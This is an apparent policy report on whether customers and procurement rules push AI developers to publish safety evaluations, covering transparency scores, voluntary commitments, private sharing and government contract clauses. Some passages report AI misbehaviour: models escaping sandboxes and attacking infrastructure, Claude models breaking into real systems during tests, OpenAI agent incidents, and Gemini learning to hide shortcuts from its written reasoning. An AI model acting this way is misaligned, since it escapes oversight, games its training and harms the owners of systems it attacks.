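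Businesses generally seem to choose AI systems more on quality than on price, but that may be changing. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, reaching 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%, despite frequent outages and a rival coding tool that did the same tasks more cheaply. In the same period, services selling access to cheap open models were among the fastest-growing suppliers on Ramp. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Businesses under this kind of pressure may start choosing cheaper models for simple work while still choosing on quality for other tasks.

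The Pentagon also chose on grounds other than price. It wanted a model with fewer restrictions, so it saw Anthropic's safety limits as a defect. In September, a federal appeals court let its ban on Claude stand (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*). By October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and was working more with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC. Removing Claude took about two months longer than planned because so many military systems relied on it, but the Pentagon accepted that disruption to get a less restricted model.

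## Whether developers with different customers publish different things

Comparing what different developers publish is one way to gauge how much their customers care about safety results, which sales data can't show. If customers influence what developers publish, a company that sells mainly to banks and software firms should publish more about safety than one that sells image-making subscriptions to the public, and a company that competes on quality should publish more than one that competes on price. Three sets of scores allow rough comparisons of this kind, although nobody designed them to isolate the effect of customers.

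### How much developers disclose

In the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed about its main model. The questions range from the sources of the training data to how the company enforces its usage rules, and only five are specifically about risks. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

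The fall in the average exaggerates the decline because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, made many of the others stricter, and added companies they had not scored before. The scores of the nine companies they assessed in both years are more informative. Seven fell and two rose, although all nine companies faced the stricter questions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

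Some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Meta, for example, described the harmful behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues connect such changes with AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. If customers strongly rewarded openness, that shift should have led to more disclosure. But it also gave developers more competitors to hide information from, which may have outweighed some pressure from customers to disclose.

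### Whether business customers make the difference

Wan and colleagues divided the 13 companies into three groups by how they sell their models. The averages below are calculated from the scores they published.

| Main customers | Developers | Average score | Average on the five risk questions | Published risk tests at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68 | 60% | 2 of 4 |
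| Businesses and consumers | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 | 23% | 2 of 7 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 | 10% | 0 of 2 |

They suggest that business customers have more use for the information. A firm that builds a product on a model takes on the model's risks, so it may want to know what data the developer used and what its tests found. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can do much less with those details. IBM appeals to this concern by advertising "enterprise-grade trust". This explanation fits quality-driven demand well, but the comparison has several problems.

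One explanation is that companies could raise their scores by taking part. Seven wrote their own reports for the index, which let them release information they had never published. The researchers compiled the other six reports, mostly from public sources. All four business-focused companies wrote their own, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which averaged only 36, so taking part can't explain most of the gap. Chance might explain it. If you picked four of these seven companies at random, 2 of the 35 possible groups would average 68 or more. Amazon also scored slightly below Google, 39 to 41.

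A more serious problem is that every business-focused company in the sample volunteered, while most of the others did not. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., Stanford CRFM, 2025) contacted 23 companies, and 30% agreed to write a report, compared with 74% the year before. It then scored six important companies that had not agreed, none of them business-focused. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere, which all sell to businesses, declined and received no score. The average of 68 is therefore probably too high for business-focused developers in general.

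One of the companies that declined said this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Wan and colleagues' explanation would predict the opposite. A company with a few large customers may prefer to answer their questions in private, in which case strong demand for safety information would lead to little publication.

The grouping also isn't based on who pays. A company counts as mixed if it both has an app in Google's store and gives programmers direct access to its model. Anthropic is therefore in the mixed group, even though large customers now bring in most of its revenue. Moving it to the business group would lower that group's average only from 68 to 64, but Anthropic's score of 46 is far below those of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

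Those three companies may have less to hide from rivals. IBM estimated its model's total cost at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers that probably used the most computing power to build their models disclose the least about it. Anthropic declined to answer 27 of the 100 questions, saying the information was proprietary, and Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Business-focused developers also had their biggest lead in the part of the index that covers training data and computing, where they scored about five times as many points as the others. A hospital choosing a model might want to know about its training data, but this lead has little to do with safety evaluations.

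### What developers publish about risk

Twelve of the 13 developers published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues think this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could encourage lawsuits from people the model harms. This doesn't explain why four companies published risk results anyway, since all four can be sued.

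The link with business customers is weaker on the five risk questions than it is overall. Of the four business-focused companies, IBM met all five, AI21 Labs met three, and Amazon and Writer met two each. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have popular consumer chatbots, met three each. Their models are also among the most capable, so they may have more dangers to test for and more outsiders asking about the results.

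Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. An incentive shared by every company can't explain scores that range from 14 to 95, but companies don't all have the same customers, so this range isn't evidence against the influence of demand. The three groups in the table account for 63% of the variation in overall scores and 40% of the variation on the risk questions. Three groups of the same sizes drawn at random would account for about 17% on average.

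Those percentages can't show that customers caused the differences, because the groups also face different pressure from rivals to be secretive and entered the sample in different ways. The speed at which some companies changed is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37 in the same year, and neither company's customers are likely to have changed nearly as much. Mistral's main model did change, from open to closed. Executives may have made that decision with customers in mind, but the scores don't show whether they did.

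### What companies promised the White House

Earlier scores give less support to the link with business customers. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on their models' abilities, limitations and safety evaluations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

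The average is somewhat inflated because companies that didn't make audio or images automatically received full marks for the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images as such. OpenAI had the highest average, but it scored 71% on the public reporting commitment, below Anthropic at 100% and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia at 86%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. IBM, Cohere, Palantir and Salesforce sell mainly to organisations, but none of them reported any. Meta did, although Wan and colleagues class it as consumer-focused. This pattern suggests that business customers do not reliably lead developers to publish safety results.

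Some of these failures may have little to do with customers. Several of the 16 companies largely don't develop models, so they had less to test. IBM did receive credit for publishing the results of adversarial testing, or red teaming, and it became much more open the following year. But the five companies that reported safety evaluations all build very advanced models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with the safety of such models. Microsoft, the forum's other member at the time, did not report any. In this sample, building advanced models predicts the publication of safety evaluations better than selling to businesses does.

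### How experts grade the developers

More recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The overall scale runs from 0 to 4.3. Eight of the nine companies also appear in the transparency index:

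| Developer | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Risk questions met (out of 5) | Safety index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Grade for information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | B- |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 0.47 | D- |
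| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0.33 | D- |

The ninth company, China's Z.ai, scored 0.88. The experts gave failing grades overall to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The safety index measures much more than disclosure, such as how companies protect whistle-blowers and whether they work with armed forces. Even the grade for information sharing depends partly on a company's attitude to regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement about superintelligence. A company could therefore publish excellent test results and still get a poor grade. The index also leaves out IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, so it can't show whether business-focused developers do better.

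A developer can be fairly open in general but disclose little about danger. DeepSeek came fourth of these eight companies on transparency but seventh on safety. In the transparency index, it met three of the four criteria about the model, such as its size and architecture, while OpenAI and Google met none. But it met only one of the five risk criteria. Software developers can use the technical information to run or modify DeepSeek's model, but they can learn little from it about whether the model would help someone attack a computer network.

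### Whether sellers of cheap models publish less

DeepSeek and Alibaba compete in a market where open models cost far less than closed ones. If buyers who choose on price give developers little reason to publish safety results, such companies should publish few. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that nine leading Chinese developers do publish few. It examined 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of these models. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813, though the companies may have tested some of them privately.

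The 3.6% figure may make these developers look more secretive about their best models than they are. SemiAnalysis counted every release equally, so a company that published results for its main model but not for 20 smaller versions would score less than 5%. The count also goes back to 2021, before long system cards became routine. The SemiAnalysis report gives no comparable figure for American or European developers, but theirs might also be low, since Chae and colleagues found many vague safety passages among the most popular open models on Hugging Face.

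Nationality doesn't explain a developer's failure to publish very well, since the three companies with failing grades in the safety index come from the United States, China and France. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the risk criteria in the transparency index, and two of the four are American.

Law is also a poor explanation for the differences in 2025. California's disclosure law had not taken effect, and Wan and colleagues believe the European Union's code of practice for AI developers came too late to influence how much companies disclosed. Comparisons from 2026 onward will be harder to interpret. A large American developer may now publish a risk summary because California requires it, so the fact that it publishes more than a cheaper foreign rival would be weaker evidence about their customers.

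The five developers of open models in the transparency index averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight developers of closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, so a developer can evidently release its model openly and still document it thoroughly, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. Open release could still lead a developer to publish less about safety. Other companies can sell access to an open model and undercut its developer, which makes it harder for the developer to recover the cost of testing. Outsiders can also download the model and run their own tests.

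The contrast between IBM and DeepSeek is consistent with customer demand affecting what developers publish. IBM sells to businesses that want reassurance about risk, whereas many of DeepSeek's users may want a capable model at a low price. But these scores don't include what customers paid, so they can't show whether price matters after accounting for country, law and open release. Comparing an expensive model with a cheap one that the same developer released at about the same time would remove most of these complications, because the two would share executives, lawyers and a home country. However, the more expensive model would probably be more capable and therefore need more testing.

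Chinese developers have recently begun to say more about the dangers of their models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax found its new M4 model could escape from a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax also said the model had broken cryptographic schemes that no one had publicly broken before. The company restricted some of these abilities in the public version and planned to offer the restricted abilities to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

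Like Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview, MiniMax's announcement is a warning that also advertises the model. Developers of open models can evidently seek prestige as well as customers who want low prices. Ma also describes DeepSeek's recent policy for assessing and reducing the risks of its models. The Future of Life Institute had criticised DeepSeek in July for having no such framework. In the policy, DeepSeek tells customers what it intends to do, whereas MiniMax announced a test result.

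### Results that arrive late or not at all

Of the 31 Chinese models with published safety results, only nine had them by the day of release. Customers who adopted any of the other 22 at launch did so without published results. If customers commonly refused to adopt a model before seeing its safety results, developers would have a strong reason to publish them by launch.

Well-known American developers have also left gaps in what they publish. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki about AI companies, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as having no technical safety report in 2025. OpenAI did publish a system card for o3 the same year, so a company that usually publishes may still make exceptions. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Wan and colleagues. The wiki also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety evaluations from weeks or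 months to a few days. A system card released on schedule may therefore contain less evidence than one that took longer.

In 2026 the dispute shifted to what developers leave out of the cards. In May OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, complained that OpenAI had not assigned these tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the California law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

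OpenAI had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older internal framework. It rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. That rating is frightening, but it also shows great skill. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI published no rating for that danger, which no customer would want.

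The status view would predict this, but status may not be the reason. OpenAI had announced its models' escape from a sandbox in July, so it wasn't trying to keep loss of control out of the news entirely. It may instead have had trouble reconciling two overlapping frameworks. Either way, the missing tiers don't seem to have held back the releases, and they drew public attention only after a watchdog pointed them out.

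### Developers that published embarrassing findings

Several developers published unflattering information in 2026, much of it in incident reports. A developer chooses which safety tests to run and is often the only one to know the results, but when a model breaks into somebody else's computer, the victim may find out and tell the public first. Incident reports are therefore weaker evidence that a developer would volunteer a bad test result.

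OpenAI's list of incidents is the longest. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so customers had used the agents for months before they could read about these failures. The list can still help a business decide how much freedom to give an agent. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks its agents completed without trouble, so a customer can't calculate a failure rate or use the list to compare OpenAI with a rival that publishes none.

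Anthropic went further in explaining its own incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it analysed four break-ins by Claude models during security tests, including those it had disclosed in July. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. That judgement is more damaging to the product than blaming only the staff's configuration error would have been, and outsiders would have struggled to reach it without Anthropic's records.

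Google disclosed a training mistake that had no outside victim. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. In effect, this taught the model to conceal what it was doing. It discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

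Of the three, Google's account is the best evidence that a developer will volunteer an embarrassing result, since outsiders would probably never have discovered the error. It also helped Google justify its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Few customers seem likely to choose or reject Gemini because of the account, whether they buy on price, quality or status. Researchers at other developers are best placed to use the finding, since they could make the same mistake.

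## Whether large customers get results published or only shown to them

A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on AI can ask to see a developer's safety results before it signs a contract, and promise to keep them confidential, so it doesn't need the developer to publish them. Strong demand for safety evidence from large customers could therefore leave the public knowing no more than before.

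### How a large customer asks for evidence

Practice varies, but a bank that wants an AI agent to handle complaints might begin by reading what each developer has published. It might then send the promising developers a questionnaire, asking whether they have tested if a stranger can trick the agent into revealing account details, and how often the trick worked. The answers are only as reliable as the people who write them, so the bank might also ask for certificates. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

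If the bank is still interested, it and the developer sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer can then send documents it doesn't publish, such as a report by outside testers who tried to break into its systems. The bank may also test the agent on old complaints.

Finally, a careful buyer wants the contract to protect against later changes to the model, because a test only describes the model on the day of the test. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy a US government clause that provides notice of a model change, access to the new model and a right to test it. But Zava warns them not to assume they have the government's bargaining power.

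At each step, the developer gives the information to one buyer. A second bank has to ask for it again, and the people whose complaints the agent handles never see it. The bank also asks mainly about its own risks, such as leaked account details, rather than dangers to strangers.

Small customers may be unable to get safety results that a developer hasn't published. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The company builds on a larger provider's AI model under standard online terms that it can't negotiate, so it has little chance of seeing unpublished test results.

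### Security audits as a precedent

Software companies have an established way to show customers evidence in private. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's assessment of how well a supplier protects its customers' data, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. US law doesn't generally require these reports. They spread because businesses that stored data with outside suppliers wanted proof that the data was safe, and many purchasing teams now won't sign a contract without one.

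Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add other subjects, such as privacy. For a "Type 1" report, the accountant assesses whether the supplier had suitable safeguards on a particular date. For a "Type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the safeguards worked over a period of months, and lists any failures. If a supplier promises to close former employees' accounts within a day, for example, the accountant might check 25 departures and find that two accounts stayed open for a week.

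The public usually can't read about those two accounts, because suppliers normally share the full report only with customers and serious prospects, under a confidentiality agreement. A supplier that wants something to publish can pay for a SOC 3 report, which gives the accountant's overall opinion without the detailed tests and results.

The use of SOC 2 security reports supports the view that buyers can make sellers disclose. Purchasing teams treat a missing report as a bad sign, and suppliers pay for audits that no law requires. But suppliers share the reports under confidentiality agreements, so the public may see only a logo on the supplier's website.

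AI developers might find it harder to create a similar system for safety evaluations. Accountants work from common criteria, but developers and buyers haven't agreed on which safety tests every model should undergo. Customers also have more reason to demand audits of data security than tests for dangers to other people. A developer's own SOC 2 report can't replace safety evaluations because it covers data protection, not how the model behaves.

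### How private sharing can replace publication

Suppose a good safety result would bring a developer $30 million in extra profit from large customers and $2 million from small ones, if those customers saw it. Publishing it would cost the developer $5 million in legal risk and help to rivals. If publishing were the only way to show customers the result, the developer would publish it, for a net gain of $27 million.

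Now suppose the developer can show the result to large customers privately at no cost. It would earn $30 million by doing so and $27 million by publishing, so it would keep the result private. The $3 million difference would remain even if large customers' demand doubled. The developer would publish only if small customers were worth more than $5 million to it.

Large customers could insist that developers publish their safety evaluations, but they have little reason to. A bank, for example, would have to use bargaining power that could have won it a lower price, and its competitors would then read the results for free.

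However, sharing results privately requires staff to answer questionnaires, and a document is harder to keep secret as more people read it. A developer with thousands of large customers, such as Anthropic, may save work by publishing one long system card instead of answering the same questions thousands of times. Publishing saves more work on results that nearly every customer asks about than on a danger that only a few care about.

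### Who pays for a safer model

Bargaining between a developer and its business customers can also hold back spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October 2026, Nikita Tsoy models one AI provider that sells to several firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost, not the provider. The provider can still profit from preventing such accidents, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

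The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies can do further safety training with their own data before they compete for customers.

Suppose ten agencies in different cities hardly compete and pay a flat fee. Extra training would cost the provider $600,000 and save each agency $100,000, or $1 million in all. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider can raise each fee by only $50,000. It would spend $600,000 to earn $500,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would all be better off if each paid $70,000 for the training, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has made its decision.

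Competition between the agencies complicates this result. Each agency gains from being safer than its rivals, so they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Competition can also make them willing to pay the provider more, which may offset the provider's tendency to spend too little. When agencies compete, the provider invests less if it charges by the token, as Anthropic mostly does, than if it charges a flat fee. This is because a higher price per token makes the agencies sell less, which leaves the provider less to gain.

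Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would raise spending, but too strict a standard could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider might fix the agencies' failure to act together.

The model covers spending on ordinary errors, such as bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to the agencies' own customers. The model doesn't include publication, but the problem of separate bargaining could also apply to testing. If a $600,000 test would save the ten agencies $1 million by showing them which tasks not to give the chatbot, the provider might not run it, for the same reason it didn't do the training.

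### Why few buyers pay for outside testing

Large customers could hire independent assessors or require developers to do so, but few do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* in March 2026. The study concludes that demand for third-party assurance falls short of its value, and identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as the main sources of demand.

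Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* lists the study's four reasons for weak demand. Regulators haven't made clear what they expect. Many organisations don't know what outside assessors can offer, and many know little about the risks of new kinds of AI. Some also worry about exposing proprietary systems. A confidentiality agreement can ease that worry, so some developers may accept outside testing only if the results stay private.

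Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* adds that some of the benefits of assurance go to people who don't pay for it. For instance, a hospital that pays to test a widely used model may help every other hospital that uses it, so each hospital has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Partnership on AI recommends making organisations more aware of AI risks and improving the quality of assessors. It expects that demand from buyers and the public may lead developers to give assessors more access, but thinks governments may have to intervene more directly. Insurance could eventually help, for example if insurers charged less to cover well-tested systems. But insurers need better assessments before they can do this, and they would mainly cover legal liability, so they would have no interest in harms for which no court would hold anyone responsible.

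At a workshop in Glasgow, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to increase demand, and 41% chose public-facing measures such as registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents, a difference of about four people. Pratt reports that attendees were less keen on insurance or on legal protection for companies whose systems had passed an assessment. Registers and incident reports could inform people who aren't customers, whereas an insurer can keep an assessment private.

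The study is more useful for its explanations than as a measurement of demand. It draws on a workshop, and Wahl (2026), of the AI insurer Armilla, writes in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that the company took part. Insurers and assessors know the market well, but they stand to gain if more companies buy their services.

### What governments ask for

Government agencies buy on behalf of the public, so they have more reason than a bank to want results published. But under current US purchasing rules, information mostly goes to the agencies themselves.

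*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies buying a large language model to request its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. According to the memo, these cards often include risks, measures to reduce them, and test scores. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results and methods of bias tests, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

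The memo does not require agencies or developers to publish these documents. It is meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so it gives agencies little reason to ask about biological weapons. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies often buy through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that what they can learn then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

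The memo could still have some effect on publication. An agency can use the documents to compare bids if its published criteria include them, so a developer without a card has a reason to write one. Publishing a finished card takes little extra effort. But the developer chooses what the card contains, and Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

A newer contract clause gives federal agencies more power to check AI models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for these agencies, made the clause mandatory for new contracts from 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers worse. The government can run automated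 tests for safety, truthfulness and bias, and can suspend its use of the model at any time.

Contractors must also provide documentation and testing methods related to the government's "unbiased AI principles" on request, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The clause overrides any conflicting commercial terms and gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. Neither article mentions a duty to publish safety results. A hospital using the same model might therefore not learn that the model's safeguards had weakened, even though the government was warned within a week.

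Britain has gone further on publication, but it requires the buyer to publish, not the developer. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The records describe what a tool does and the risks of using it, but the standard doesn't require developers to release their safety evaluations. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* also covers a plan to build an AI self-assessment tool into government procurement. If it stays a self-assessment, buyers will still have to rely on the supplier's own account.

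British defence and security agencies want outside assurance partly because they need to check suppliers' claims and have too few skilled staff to do it themselves, according to a report from Imperial College London. It also lists difficulty sharing information, lack of money and slow purchasing as obstacles. Even a government buyer may therefore struggle to get evidence in private, let alone have it published.

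### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Government buyers don't always use their power to make AI safer. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded permission to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

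GSA proposed something similar for its own contracts in March 2026. Its draft clause would have prohibited an AI system from refusing to answer because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that the draft didn't define this term clearly, and that developers can't easily separate or disable safeguards built in during training. The draft would also have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. GSA dropped that licence from its June draft, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

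Customers who want different things from a model could make its developer less willing to publish some results. If a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon, a hospital might find that reassuring and a military buyer might see it as a defect. The developer can privately show the hospital how often the model refuses and show the military buyer how capable the model is. If it publishes both results, each customer can see what the developer showed the other.

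### Whether private sharing is enough

Some information should stay private, such as how to exploit an unfixed weakness. A developer may also be more candid with one customer than with the public, since a confidential report is less likely to reach a journalist or someone who wants to sue.

But developers may not be candid even when they share results confidentially. A policy brief on AI assurance by CETaS (2024), a British research centre for technology and security, found that suppliers can be reluctant to be open about commercial intellectual property. A developer that shows different customers different documents can also leave out whatever each one would dislike. Publication makes this harder, because customers, researchers and rivals can all compare the same document with what they have seen the model do.

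The security argument for withholding results also applies mainly to details of how an attack works. A developer can publish how often an attack succeeded and whether it has fixed the weakness without explaining how to carry out the attack. A public summary modelled on SOC 3 would be a start, but it would need to include the failure rates that a SOC 3 report leaves out.

The case for publication is strongest when the people at risk aren't customers. Patients can't ask to see a hospital's confidential file on its AI system, and identity theft victims can't ask to see the file on the chatbot the criminal used. A confidentiality agreement may also discourage a customer from warning anyone about such dangers, even if it finds evidence of them in a developer's documents.

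Governments could change this cheaply by posting the cards they already collect on a public website, with dangerous details removed. They could also refuse to buy from developers that don't publish. But U.S. civilian agencies may be too small a market to demand much, since the potential value of all their AI contracts is a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in each quarter. The Pentagon has far more to spend, but it has used its bargaining power to seek fewer restrictions.
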